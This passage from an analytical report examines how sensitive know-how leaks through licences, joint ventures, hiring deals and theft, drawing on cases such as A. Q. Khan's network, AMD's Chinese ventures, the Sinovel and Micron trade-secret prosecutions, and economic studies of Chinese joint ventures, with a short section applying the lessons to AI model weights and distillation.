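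Some of this may have been deliberate. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Laufer also writes that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him. The Dutch justice minister replied that he knew of no source for the claim, and the criminal file has disappeared, so the matter may never be settled. If Lubbers was right, two governments saw the leak but misjudged what watching it would achieve.

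### The order from Dubai

Khan first bought parts for Pakistan and later sold them to others. Libya approached him in 1997. In September 2000 it received two sample P-2 centrifuges and ordered parts for 10,000 more. Laufer traces the P-2 to one of the German designs that Khan had translated in 1974, while Argos traced the machines found in Libya and Iran to the 4M. On either account, the know-how had come through FDO, and Libya was still willing to buy it more than 25 years later.

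Some of the parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, a Malaysian firm with about 30 permanent staff. The fullest account is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who knew Khan from selling air conditioning to his laboratory, brought SCOPE an order for parts that he said were for the oil and gas industry. The customer on paper was a Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries. The police put the order at about 13 million Malaysian ringgit, and The Washington Times (2004) quoted the company's own figure of $3.4 million, which is roughly the same sum. Laufer, who gives $13 million, seems to have confused the two currencies.

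Here the customers made sure that the factory learned very little, whereas in most leaks the factory learns too much. Tahir arranged for a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to work at SCOPE as a technical consultant from April 2002. Tinner chose and installed machines, recommended the aluminium and supplied the drawings. Whenever a component was finished he took its drawing back, telling the staff that he was safeguarding trade secrets. They found this normal, as most engineers would. He also erased drawings from the factory's computer, and when he left in October 2003 he took the hard disk with him. Most of these steps are standard advice for a firm that wants to keep its know-how secret. They also helped the network, because they left investigators with fewer records and kept the workers from seeing the whole machine.

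SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The Malaysian state saw routine exports of aluminium parts to a trading company. Malaysian nuclear law did not cover such parts, the aluminium was not a controlled material, and a spokeswoman for SCOPE's parent group said it had no duty to tell the government more than customs normally required. Disclosure alone probably would not have helped. When the police later showed photographs of the parts to the country's nuclear licensing board, its experts could not confidently identify them as centrifuge parts without already knowing that a network was supplying Libya.

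The police concluded that Tahir and Tinner had misled SCOPE's management, but there are reasons for caution. CBS News reported that the prime minister's son controlled the company, and the police relied heavily on what Tahir and the staff told them. The company's statements also do not quite match. In one, the customer never identified the intended use, while in Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* a representative says the company was told the parts were for oil and gas. The same article says SCOPE had set up its factory specifically for this order, which should have made it curious about the customer. But if the licensing board's experts could not recognise the parts, it is quite believable that a machine shop didn't.

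American and British intelligence were already investigating the network, which the contract had not exposed. On 4 October 2003 officials searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held just over 25,000 parts of nine kinds, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. CIA and MI6 officers went to the Malaysian police five weeks later. In December Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on television and received a pardon. The authorities still missed some shipments. Tahir told the police that electrical equipment had reached Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and another container of centrifuge parts arrived in Libya in March 2004.

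This case has much the strongest evidence in this section of a malevolent third party. Libya had received blueprints for a nuclear weapon as well as parts for enrichment, so the purpose is not in serious doubt. It is less clear whether Libya could have built a bomb. The seized parts did not include rotors, the component that spins, and the police said that no factory in Malaysia could make a complete centrifuge. The network had divided the work so that each supplier had only a piece of it. The network also tried to build up Libya's own know-how. Tahir said that Peter Griffin, a British businessman, had planned a machine shop there and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for lathe courses. This would look like ordinary technical assistance on an invoice.

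### Help with a failed rocket

In the 1990s American manufacturers sent satellites to China for launch on its Long March rockets. A launch contract requires the two sides to exchange some engineering data, and when a rocket fails, the customer and its insurers want to know why. A launch carrying a Hughes satellite failed on 26 January 1995. The first Long March 3B failed on 15 February 1996 while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. American firms helped look for the causes of both failures, and investigators later accused them of giving China technical help without a licence.

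In the Loral case, the insurers of Apstar 1A, the next satellite due to fly on the rocket, pressed China to set up a review by outside engineers, according to *Commercial Space Insurance*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's Cox Report on American technology in China. Loral helped to form the review committee, which gave the Chinese a report before anyone had consulted the State Department's licensing officials. Loral acknowledged in 1998 that this had broken its own policies. The insurers had a sensible motive for asking for more know-how to change hands, since they stood to pay for the next failure. Their role gives some reason to doubt that insurance will make firms more careful with dangerous know-how.

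The government monitored the satellite more closely than the discussions about the failure. Exporters needed a licence for each satellite, and the Defense Department sent monitors to the launch site. The House Select Committee thought there were too few monitors and objected that the manufacturers supervised the guards. The review of the failure took place in meetings and written reports, and some of the technical information went to insurance brokers and underwriters. The Committee could not establish whether officials reviewed or monitored what passed to and from the insurers.

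What China gained from Loral's advice is disputed. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999) reports an interagency team's conclusion that the advice may have helped China find the cause of the failure sooner and could make its rockets more reliable. The team was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, because they could apply the same approach to any rocket or missile. Such general, tacit knowledge is likely to stay useful for longer than the repair of one guidance system, but it is also much harder to prove that anybody used it.

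The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology written for members of Congress, records that at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to national security. It also notes that China reported 28 consecutive successful launches after the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996. This run is consistent with the committee's case but does little to prove it, because Chinese engineers were also working on the problem. Western customers also wanted the rockets to be more reliable, since the rockets carried their satellites.

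China rejected the accusations. A Chinese rebuttal posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) argued that the method used to calculate the forces between a satellite and its rocket relies on a simplified mechanical model from which nobody can reconstruct the satellite. That addresses the fear about satellite secrets, but not the interagency team's main worry, which was about methods of diagnosis. Clinton administration officials also maintained that licensing and monitoring ruled out help with the rockets, but this is a weak reply to the complaint that the firms bypassed licensing.

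Loral settled in 2002, agreeing to a $20 million fine. Hughes and Boeing, which by then owned the Hughes satellite business, settled for $32 million in early 2003. The settlements came six and eight years after the rockets failed, and because they were civil settlements, no court decided whether the advice had improved a missile. Congress had already moved licensing of satellite exports back to the State Department, effective March 1999.

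There is therefore a fairly strong case that these transfers were unlawful, but a weaker one that they were harmful. China was a potential military adversary, but that does not make it a malevolent third party, since it was a party to the work from the start.

### AMD's processors

AMD, an American chip designer, says it told the government about its Chinese ventures in advance, whereas the government says it had not licensed the help in the case of the failed rockets. In 2016 AMD licensed its x86 processor technology, the kind used in most personal computers and servers, to a Chinese holding company called THATIC. The price was $293 million plus royalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). This was a large sum for AMD, which was short of money at the time.

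Two joint ventures between AMD and a Chinese partner, THATIC, did the work. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* reports that AMD owned 51% of one, HMC, and 30% of the other, Hygon, and that THATIC held the rest. According to TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019), the US Commerce Department said that Sugon, a supercomputer maker, had a majority stake in THATIC and minority stakes in both ventures, and that the Chinese military used Sugon computers containing the resulting processor.

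Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the deal, published that June. The Journal's sources said that AMD had devised a complex structure to get around American rules, and that officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments had raised national security concerns. The Journal also reported that AMD had removed features such as encryption that would clearly have brought the chips under export controls. If so, AMD's engineers were designing around the rules, which, like tax planning, is often legal.

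AMD replied that it had "diligently and proactively" briefed Commerce, Defense and other agencies, starting in 2015, and had met no objections. According to Fortune (2019), AMD also said that the technology did not involve its high-performance chips and that Commerce had approved it for sharing. The newspaper stood by its story. Both accounts could be true, since some officials may have been alarmed by the transfer while others found no rule that let them stop it. Officials' memos from 2015 and 2016 would show whether this happened. AMD did not hide the ventures, and nobody has shown that it broke the export rules. The government seems to have been held back by limited powers and reluctance to use them. Congress widened investment review in 2018, two years too late to affect this deal.

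The contract did contain a safeguard. In CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*, an AMD spokesperson said the ventures could sell their processors only for certain markets, which excluded military uses. Given what Commerce said about Sugon's supercomputers, that safeguard seems to have failed, although a weather service and a military laboratory can share a computer without anyone selling a chip to the army. Restricting whom the ventures may sell to does little to control how the processors are used after the sale. It is also not obvious how AMD, with 30% of Hygon, would have found out about military use.

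In early June 2019 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company was not licensing any designs beyond Zen, the first generation it had supplied. Later that month Commerce put Sugon, THATIC and both ventures on the Entity List, a BIS list of organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. Commentators at the time thought this effectively ended the partnership. The listing stopped AMD's help with later designs, but it could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned in the previous three years, just as terminating a private contract cannot take back know-how already shared.

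How much damage followed is unknown. Commerce stated that Sugon was acting against American interests, and a link to a foreign military is a real concern. This is evidence about who was using the processors, but it does not show that those users did anything they could not have done with chips bought elsewhere.

### Licences that come with the staff

A know-how contract can escape review even when the recipient is not hostile. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI company Inflection for a licence to its models and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, with most of the staff. Mexico Business News' *Nvidia Licenses Groq Chip Tech, Hires CEO in Deal Shift* puts the price at $650 million. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia made a similar but larger deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. It took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and Groq's chief executive, Jonathan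 Ross, and its chief operating officer moved to Nvidia. Groq continued as a separate company under a new chief executive. The price is uncertain. Bloomberg put it at $20 billion, and Reuters, as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia's $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), put it at $17 billion.

The licence gives the buyer the right to use the designs, and the people bring the tacit knowledge needed to make them work. Together, the licence and the people can transfer nearly everything an acquirer would want except the legal entity. Meta and Manus could have used the same arrangement instead of a sale.

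The form of the deal matters because companies must report most large acquisitions to the authorities, who can block them. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that a licence and a round of hiring look, on paper, like two ordinary business decisions, and neither normally needs a filing. Groq did not file. Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia Groq Deal* reports Nvidia's position that it did not acquire Groq and that Groq remains independent.

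Critics think the label is false. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which senators wrote that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Because the licence is "non-exclusive", any other chip company may still take one from Groq. The critics' best argument is that such a licence is now worth less, because they expect the technology to fall behind now that the people who were improving it work for Nvidia. That seems right as economics, but it is for the authorities and perhaps the courts to decide whether it makes the deal a merger in law.

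Regulators have still scrutinised deals that take this form. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because it saw no serious threat to competition. In the United States, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission promised in January 2026 to look at such deals, and Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked his agency and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. The Justice Department had opened an inquiry into Nvidia and Groq soon after their deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Press reports in September 2026 suggested that the inquiry could lead to fines but was unlikely to lead to an order to unwind the deal. By then the engineers had been at Nvidia for about nine months, and no authority can make them forget Groq's designs or easily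 make them go back.

None of this makes the deals dangerous to security. The companies announced them, the recipients are large American firms, and the suspected harm is to competition. They are a useful comparison because the parties had no need to deceive anyone. Nvidia and Groq published the outline of a transfer worth at least $17 billion, and it still did not trigger the review that a purchase of the same technology would have. A firm that wanted to avoid attention could use the same kind of deal for a far smaller sum without announcing it.

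### The contracts nobody investigated

These cases came to light because of a ship's cargo, an exploding rocket, a newspaper investigation and a price in the billions. Contracts under which engineers taught other engineers something useful, without further consequences, do not lead to parliamentary inquiries. Four bad outcomes would be alarming among a hundred sensitive contracts but negligible among a million, and these cases do not show which number is closer to the actual total.

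In 1987 it emerged that two Czech trainees might have had access to FDO's secret centrifuge research from 1968 onwards, four years before Khan arrived. At the height of the Cold War, Czech trainees would have seemed at least as worrying as a Pakistani metallurgist with a Dutch education. Kernenergie in Nederland reports the possible access but no leak. The trainees may have taken nothing, or they may have taken something without anyone noticing. Undetected leaks don't enter the record, so a list of known leaks could understate the danger as easily as exaggerate it.

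Hindsight can also make ordinary behavior look suspicious. Khan's questions about other people's projects look damning now, but curious engineers ask such questions all the time, and SCOPE's staff were right that consultants often guard their drawings. An official who treated every such sign as a warning would stop a great deal of harmless work. To measure how much, someone would have to choose a set of know-how contracts before learning how they turned out, then follow every recipient.

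## Measurements: how know-how spreads through licences and joint ventures

Economists have partly avoided the bias towards notorious cases by studying large numbers of ordinary transfers. They have added up what firms spend on teaching one another and followed thousands of Chinese companies before and after they entered joint ventures. Their work gives a fair idea of how much help a recipient needs and how far know-how spreads beyond the company that signed the contract.

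### What it costs to move a process

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of moving a manufacturing process from a plant in one country to a plant in another. For 26 projects, he added up the value of the resources that firms used to make the transfer succeed, including engineers' time, training, and the losses while staff learned to run the new plant properly. These transfer costs averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. They fell as the owner gained experience of starting up the same process elsewhere.

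Teece's figures show that a working factory is costly to copy, even though a buyer can copy a drawing at almost no cost, as Arrow had written of information in general.

The sample is small, and it covers only firms that agreed to cooperate with a researcher and wanted their recipients to succeed. Someone who buys a stolen manual can't ask the supplier for help when the process fails, so learning to use it could cost much more. But a weapons programme can tolerate waste that would bankrupt a commercial plant. Firms also tend to keep the know-how that is hardest to write down or teach inside subsidiaries they own outright, so the know-how they license to outsiders is probably easier than average to pass on.

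### Which channels carry the most

The Pentagon wanted to know which technology transfers it should try to stop, and the Defense Science Board studied the question in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). The report is usually named after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. Its four subcommittees covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as computer chips. They rated 17 ways of transferring technology by how effectively each conveyed the ability to design and make things.

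| Rating | Channels, in descending order |
|---|---|
| High | Factories handed over ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, training in high-technology fields |
| Effective | Processing equipment with know-how, engineering documents and data, consulting, licences with know-how |
| Moderate | Written proposals, processing equipment without know-how, commercial visits |
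| Low | Licences without know-how, sales of products without operating and maintenance data, unwritten proposals, commercial literature, trade exhibits |

Licences appear in three of the four groups. The task force warned that the name of a deal is often misleading and advised officials to look at how much know-how the deal transfers. Know-how passes most effectively when the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, runs into new problems and asks again, usually for several years. AMD's licence to its Chinese partners, which came with joint ventures, would rank near the top of this list, and a sale of finished processors would rank near the bottom. The task force thought engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

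It also thought that teaching works only if the recipient has a clear goal, enough money, competent people, and suppliers of parts and equipment. The Soviet Union had all of these. Libya had the goal and the money but lacked skilled people, and was sending technicians to Spain to learn to use a lathe.

This ranking is expert opinion, and the task force called it "obviously arbitrary". Nobody measured what any recipient could do before and after a transfer. The four subcommittees agreed closely, but they drew their members from similar companies, which may have shared blind spots. Most members worked for firms that sold high-technology products, and they recommended freeing most product sales from control, which suited their employers. But they also wanted tighter control of licences and joint ventures, from which the same firms could earn money. Teece's results give the ranking some independent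 support, because firms would not spend so much on teaching if the documents were enough.

The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about private contracts as the economic theory. Some computer sales to Communist countries came with safeguards, such as visits by the seller's staff or monthly accounts of how the buyer had used the machine. The seller had to report its own customer's violations, and the Board's task force doubted that sellers did so rigorously. The government also could not rely on firms to guard their secrets out of self-interest. In three of the four industries, some companies had repeatedly sold know-how that their competitors considered proprietary, in return for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

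The task force also complained that the export office, which received more than 200 licence applications a day, appeared to give selling products as much attention as teaching know-how. American consultants could help set up factories abroad, and foreign students could train in advanced American laboratories, without the government knowing of every case.

### When documents are not enough

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of how much can be learned from documents, because much of the basic physics is public. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designers depend on judgement acquired by working with experienced colleagues, so a country that stopped training designers could gradually lose the ability to make the weapons. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet physicists a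 detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but they did not test their own version until 1949.

The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks. The Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium, which probably determined the timing regardless of what its designers knew. American designers also had a reason to tell interviewers that their experience was irreplaceable. Khan's career is perhaps a better illustration. He had spent years around the centrifuges and brought the drawings to Pakistan, but he still kept writing to Urenco's staff and contractors for help.

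### Joint ventures in China

The best statistical evidence comes from China, which for years required foreign companies in many industries to take a local partner and expected them to bring technology. American officials complained about these "forced joint ventures" when they started the trade war in 2018.

In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) used a model of the world economy to study China's policy of giving multinationals access to its market in return for technology. They concluded that the policy had significantly affected innovation and welfare worldwide. But they assumed that the exchange takes place and used data on patents and investment to set its terms. Their model can therefore help estimate what the policy was worth, but it is of little use for measuring how much know-how leaked from any particular venture.

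Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, followed individual firms instead. They matched the Chinese government's list of joint ventures to its survey of industrial firms and to patent records for 1998 to 2007. The survey covers state-owned firms, and private ones with annual sales of at least 5 million yuan. In these data, know-how can travel in three steps: from the foreign investor to the venture, from the venture to the Chinese company that co-owns it, and on to firms with no stake in the deal. The contract provides only for the first step.

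The main difficulty is that foreign investors choose good partners. The Chinese companies they picked were already larger, more productive and more inventive than average, so they would have outperformed other firms even if they had learned nothing. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared how each partner changed after its venture began with how firms that never became partners changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have developed in parallel without the ventures. The study found no systematic difference in their trends in the seven years before a venture began, which supports this assumption, although investors might still have recognised companies that were about to improve.

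In the revised version of the paper, forming a joint venture raised the Chinese partner's productivity by about 7% and its patent applications by about 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the productivity gain is wide, from roughly 1% to 14%, and an estimator that allows the effect to vary between firms and over time gives 15%. The first version put the gain at 5%, according to *The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published that version. Jiang and colleagues also reported in the first version that, on simple averages, partners' productivity grew more slowly than that of unrelated Chinese firms, so the gain appears only after statistical adjustment. Partners probably did learn something, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

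Partners in ventures with American firms gained nearly 13% in productivity, compared with about 6.5% for partners in ventures with firms from other countries. This difference would be expected if the gains came from know-how and American firms had more of it to pass on, but the American figure is imprecise.

The ventures themselves were about 30% more productive than other Chinese firms in the first version. That gap is harder to interpret because a venture also gets foreign capital and managers. Of the three effects, it worries the foreign investor least, because the investor intended to share the know-how with the venture.

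### Firms outside the contract

Jiang and colleagues looked for leaks to unrelated firms using the share of each industry's sales that came from joint ventures. Before 2002, an increase of one percentage point in that share was associated with about 0.9% higher productivity among other Chinese firms in the industry. From 2002, after China had joined the World Trade Organization, the figure was about 1.5%. Firms in industries that sold to the ventures' industries also became more productive in this later period, perhaps because the ventures taught suppliers to meet higher standards. Firms in industries that bought from the ventures' industries showed no sign of productivity gains.

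The increase after 2001 came even though China was dropping many of its joint venture requirements and promising better protection for intellectual property. Jiang and colleagues suggest that investors transferred more technology once they felt safer, which left more for others to pick up. If they are right, stronger protection for secrets can increase the total know-how that spreads. Other explanations are possible, because joining the World Trade Organization also meant lower tariffs and more competition, which affected some industries more than others.

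Know-how might have reached outside firms through social gatherings, staff changing jobs, shared suppliers or theft. Productivity figures do not show which of these occurred, and would look the same whether someone stole a trade secret or an engineer lawfully took experience to a new job.

In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) used a more specific test for learning. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of Chinese car models across many measures of quality. Suppose one foreign carmaker is known for its engines and another for quiet cabins. If their Chinese partners only had more money, the partners' own cars should improve all round, but if they were learning, the first partner's cars should have relatively good engines and the second's relatively quiet cabins. Bai and colleagues found this kind of resemblance between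 the Chinese partners' cars and those of the foreign carmakers.

In the working paper, Bai and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations, including proximity, similar customers, brand image and patent transfers. They traced part of the learning to workers moving between firms and to shared suppliers. Neither route requires anyone to copy a confidential document, so a ban on disclosing documents would have missed much of that learning.

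Learning through these ownership ties accounted for a modest 8.3% of the improvement in the affiliated Chinese models between 2001 and 2014, relative to models from unaffiliated Chinese firms. This figure leaves out anything that all Chinese carmakers learned from foreign firms, so it doesn't measure the whole leak. It also covers only one industry, in which know-how took years to show up in a finished car.

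### Pressure to hand it over

Business surveys measure whether companies feel pushed to transfer technology. In the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's 2019 survey of its members, 20% of respondents said they had felt compelled to transfer technology to keep their access to the market, up from 10% two years earlier. Each company had to decide for itself whether a partner's hard bargaining counted as compulsion. A company that willingly shared its methods for a good fee would presumably answer no. Companies with a grievance may also be more likely to respond. The answers are useful evidence of how foreign firms experienced the Chinese market, but they don't show what know-how was transferred or whether it was sensitive.

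Companies' choices are perhaps more informative than their complaints. Wholly foreign-owned businesses' share of foreign direct investment in China rose from 36% in 1997 to 77% in 2012, while the share of joint ventures with shared equity fell from 43% to 19%. NBER suggests that foreign companies found it easier to protect their technology when they owned the whole business. The rules had also changed, so companies that had never wanted a partner no longer needed one. Sole ownership reduces leaks but does not end them. In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues estimated that joint ventures benefited other firms "perhaps twice" as much as wholly foreign-owned businesses did, so substantial leaks occur even without a local partner.

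### Recipients missing from the data

All of these studies measure commercial diffusion. They cover factories, carmakers and other industrial firms, and measure costs, productivity, patents and the quality of cars. A front company buying for a weapons programme would probably be missing from the data or be recorded as an ordinary manufacturer. The studies therefore cannot be used to estimate what fraction of leaks reach a malevolent third party, which is the figure that matters most in the licensor's calculation.

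Productivity measurements are not a reliable guide to what such a buyer could achieve, either. Productivity is an average over everything a firm makes, whereas a weapons programme may need only a few devices that work. But the evidence that know-how takes years to teach suggests that a group with one stolen file would often fail. Khan's network dealt with this problem by hiring an engineer to set up the Malaysian factory and arranging training for the customer. Someone planning serious harm can also buy teaching if they have enough money and the teacher doesn't know or care what it is for.

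### Does AI know-how move in the same way?

Model weights can be copied perfectly, and their holder doesn't need to know how to train a model, so Arrow's description fits them much better than Teece's. The same is true of a finished dataset or the files of an RL environment.

AI also weakens the Bucy report's case for worrying less about product sales. The task force put them near the bottom of its ranking because reverse engineering rarely worked, but distillation is a kind of reverse engineering that does transfer some of a product's abilities. Other parts of the ranking hold up well. A vendor of RL environments and an AI developer that keeps returning with new requirements have the kind of relationship that the task force wanted to watch most closely. So do a chip designer and a company that licenses its technology and hires its engineers.

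AI methods are certainly spreading quickly, but it is much less clear how. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that a lead in AI lasts only months and is not worth sacrificing safety rules for. The figures are good evidence that Chinese developers were catching up at the time, but they measure performance, not transfers of know-how. Chinese engineers may have read published papers, studied openly released models, distilled closed ones, hired experienced people, or had the same ideas independently. Only some of these involve a contract. Even when the gap is small on one set of tests, there can still be a larger gap on harder work.

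*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) gives a more recent example. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, has developed its own language model with 560 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The basic skill of training a large model has evidently spread well beyond a few specialist laboratories.

Wu and colleagues also found that in June 2026, American AI developers asked for at least 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese ones for 1.6. The Chinese average counts recruitment from universities as zero years. Among advertisements that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, still well below the American one. This suggests that an AI developer can manage with fewer experienced staff than the theory of tacit knowledge predicts.

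Job advertisements are only indirect evidence, because they state a minimum and the people hired may have far more experience. China's government also encourages companies to hire new graduates. A few experienced engineers could be teaching many beginners, and advertisements for the beginners would not show how much depended on those few. If so, one senior engineer who leaves might transfer more know-how than the loss of a hundred documents would.

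The method that Bai and colleagues used on cars could help settle the matter. Researchers could check whether a developer's models start to show the distinctive strengths and mistakes of another company's models after the two companies begin to share a data vendor, or after engineers move between them. A shared pattern of unusual mistakes might let researchers distinguish this kind of learning from independent progress, whereas a narrowing gap in overall scores could result from either.

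## Court records: what happens after a confidentiality promise is broken

Courts have to distinguish a stolen trade secret from an engineer's lawful experience, which is impossible from productivity figures alone. Court records also provide real figures for quantities that were only assumed in the deterrence condition, such as how long a judgment takes and how much of a loss the owner recovers.

### Sinovel and the turbine software

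AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, makes the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Its largest customer was Sinovel, a turbine maker in Beijing. In March 2011, according to the Justice Department's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracts to buy over $700 million more. On 7 March Dejan Karabasevic, who ran automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, copied source code from a company computer in Wisconsin. In April Sinovel refused a shipment and stopped paying.

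AMSC had encrypted the software and was fairly sure that no customer could have cracked it. North American Wind Power's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage* recounts that in June, AMSC's programmers found Sinovel's turbines in China running a version of the software that AMSC had never sold. GBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018) describes how managers then identified one man by asking who had the access, motive and ability, and comparing the answers with records of travel to China.

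Karabasevic confessed, and that September, six months after the theft, an Austrian court sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to pay AMSC $270,000. According to Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case*, his new contract with Sinovel would have paid him $1.7 million over six years.

The case against Sinovel took much longer. The company said that it had developed the disputed technology itself, that AMSC's products did not meet the contract, and that AMSC had not protected its code properly. American prosecutors charged Sinovel in June 2013, and a jury convicted it in January 2018, almost seven years after the theft. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million and estimated AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

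Prosecutors said in 2013 that the fine could reach twice the loss on each count, or more than $1.6 billion. The court imposed $1.5 million, which is the ordinary federal limit of $500,000 for each of three counts. This may be because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a jury must find any fact that raises a criminal fine above the ordinary limit.

The $550 million reflects the loss of Sinovel as a customer as well as the value of the code. Sinovel had provided three quarters of AMSC's revenue, so its departure would have been ruinous even without a theft, though having the code made it much easier for Sinovel to leave. AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

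Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss and less than Sinovel had owed for goods already delivered. AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing for its shareholders, contains the agreement. In return for the money, AMSC licensed Sinovel to use, copy and modify the control software for one class of turbine, including the source code. For a second program, Sinovel got only the version that machines run, which people cannot easily read or change. AMSC also promised not to sue Sinovel's customers over the technology the deal covered, and to ask the Justice Department to consider dropping the charges against two Sinovel employees.

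This was probably a sensible bargain for a shrunken company, and AMSC (2018) reported in December that Sinovel had paid in full. But the bargain did not recover the knowledge. It made Sinovel a licensee of the software it had stolen, which would have been a poor result for the public if that software had been dangerous.

Prosecutors were also lucky that Sinovel had installed the stolen software in several turbines in Massachusetts, and that the American firms that built the turbines helped the investigation. A recipient that used the code only in its own country would have left far less evidence within reach of an American court.

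### Micron, UMC and Jinhua

In 2016 UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, signed a technology cooperation agreement with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company that wanted to make memory chips. Jinhua would provide money and equipment, and UMC would develop the manufacturing process. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The engineers had a duty to keep Micron's information confidential, but prosecutors said some of them brought Micron files to UMC. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in 2017. The United States indicted both companies in 2018 and valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

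UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. The fine was under 1% of the prosecution's upper estimate of the trade secrets' value, although that estimate covered more than UMC admitted.

In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty after a trial without a jury, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports her conclusion that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. UMC's plea established that a secret had reached UMC, but to convict Jinhua, prosecutors had to prove what passed under the cooperation agreement and what Jinhua knew about its origin. That is hard when the recipient has a contract to buy technology, because it can say it believed the seller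 owned what it was selling.

An acquittal means the state did not prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so it leaves open whether Jinhua has any of Micron's know-how. Micron's own lawsuits also left this unresolved. Micron settled with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in 2023, and the companies did not publish the terms.

In 2018, more than five years before the verdict, the Commerce Department blacklisted Jinhua and cut it off from American chipmaking equipment. Supporters of such measures can point out that a court would have been far too slow to stop the project. Jinhua can reply that it suffered most of the punishment for an offence that nobody proved.

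### Roth and the drone project

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force research contract held by a small local firm, Atmospheric Glow Technologies. The project used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to change airflow over the wings of military drones. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, see technical data from the project. In 2006 he took project documents on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

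The Arms Export Control Act, which covers military technology, treats showing controlled data to a foreign student as an export that needs a licence, much as the deemed export rule does for civilian technology. It punishes only people who break it wilfully. Roth argued that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled military items. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that they had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The officer's warning was damaging evidence that he did.

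A jury convicted Roth in September 2008, just over two years after the trip, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison, though no punishment could remove what the students had learned. Prosecutors did not have to show that Roth or the students wished to harm the United States, or that anyone built a better drone, and the court did not have to put a figure on the loss.

Roth's case suggests that a law requiring permission for a transfer is much easier to enforce than one that depends on the transfer's purpose. But under such a law, someone can go to prison for teaching students whom nobody has shown to be dangerous.

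### Ding's notes from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom chips, the network cards between them, and the software that makes them work together on large AI models, but did not include the weights of a model.

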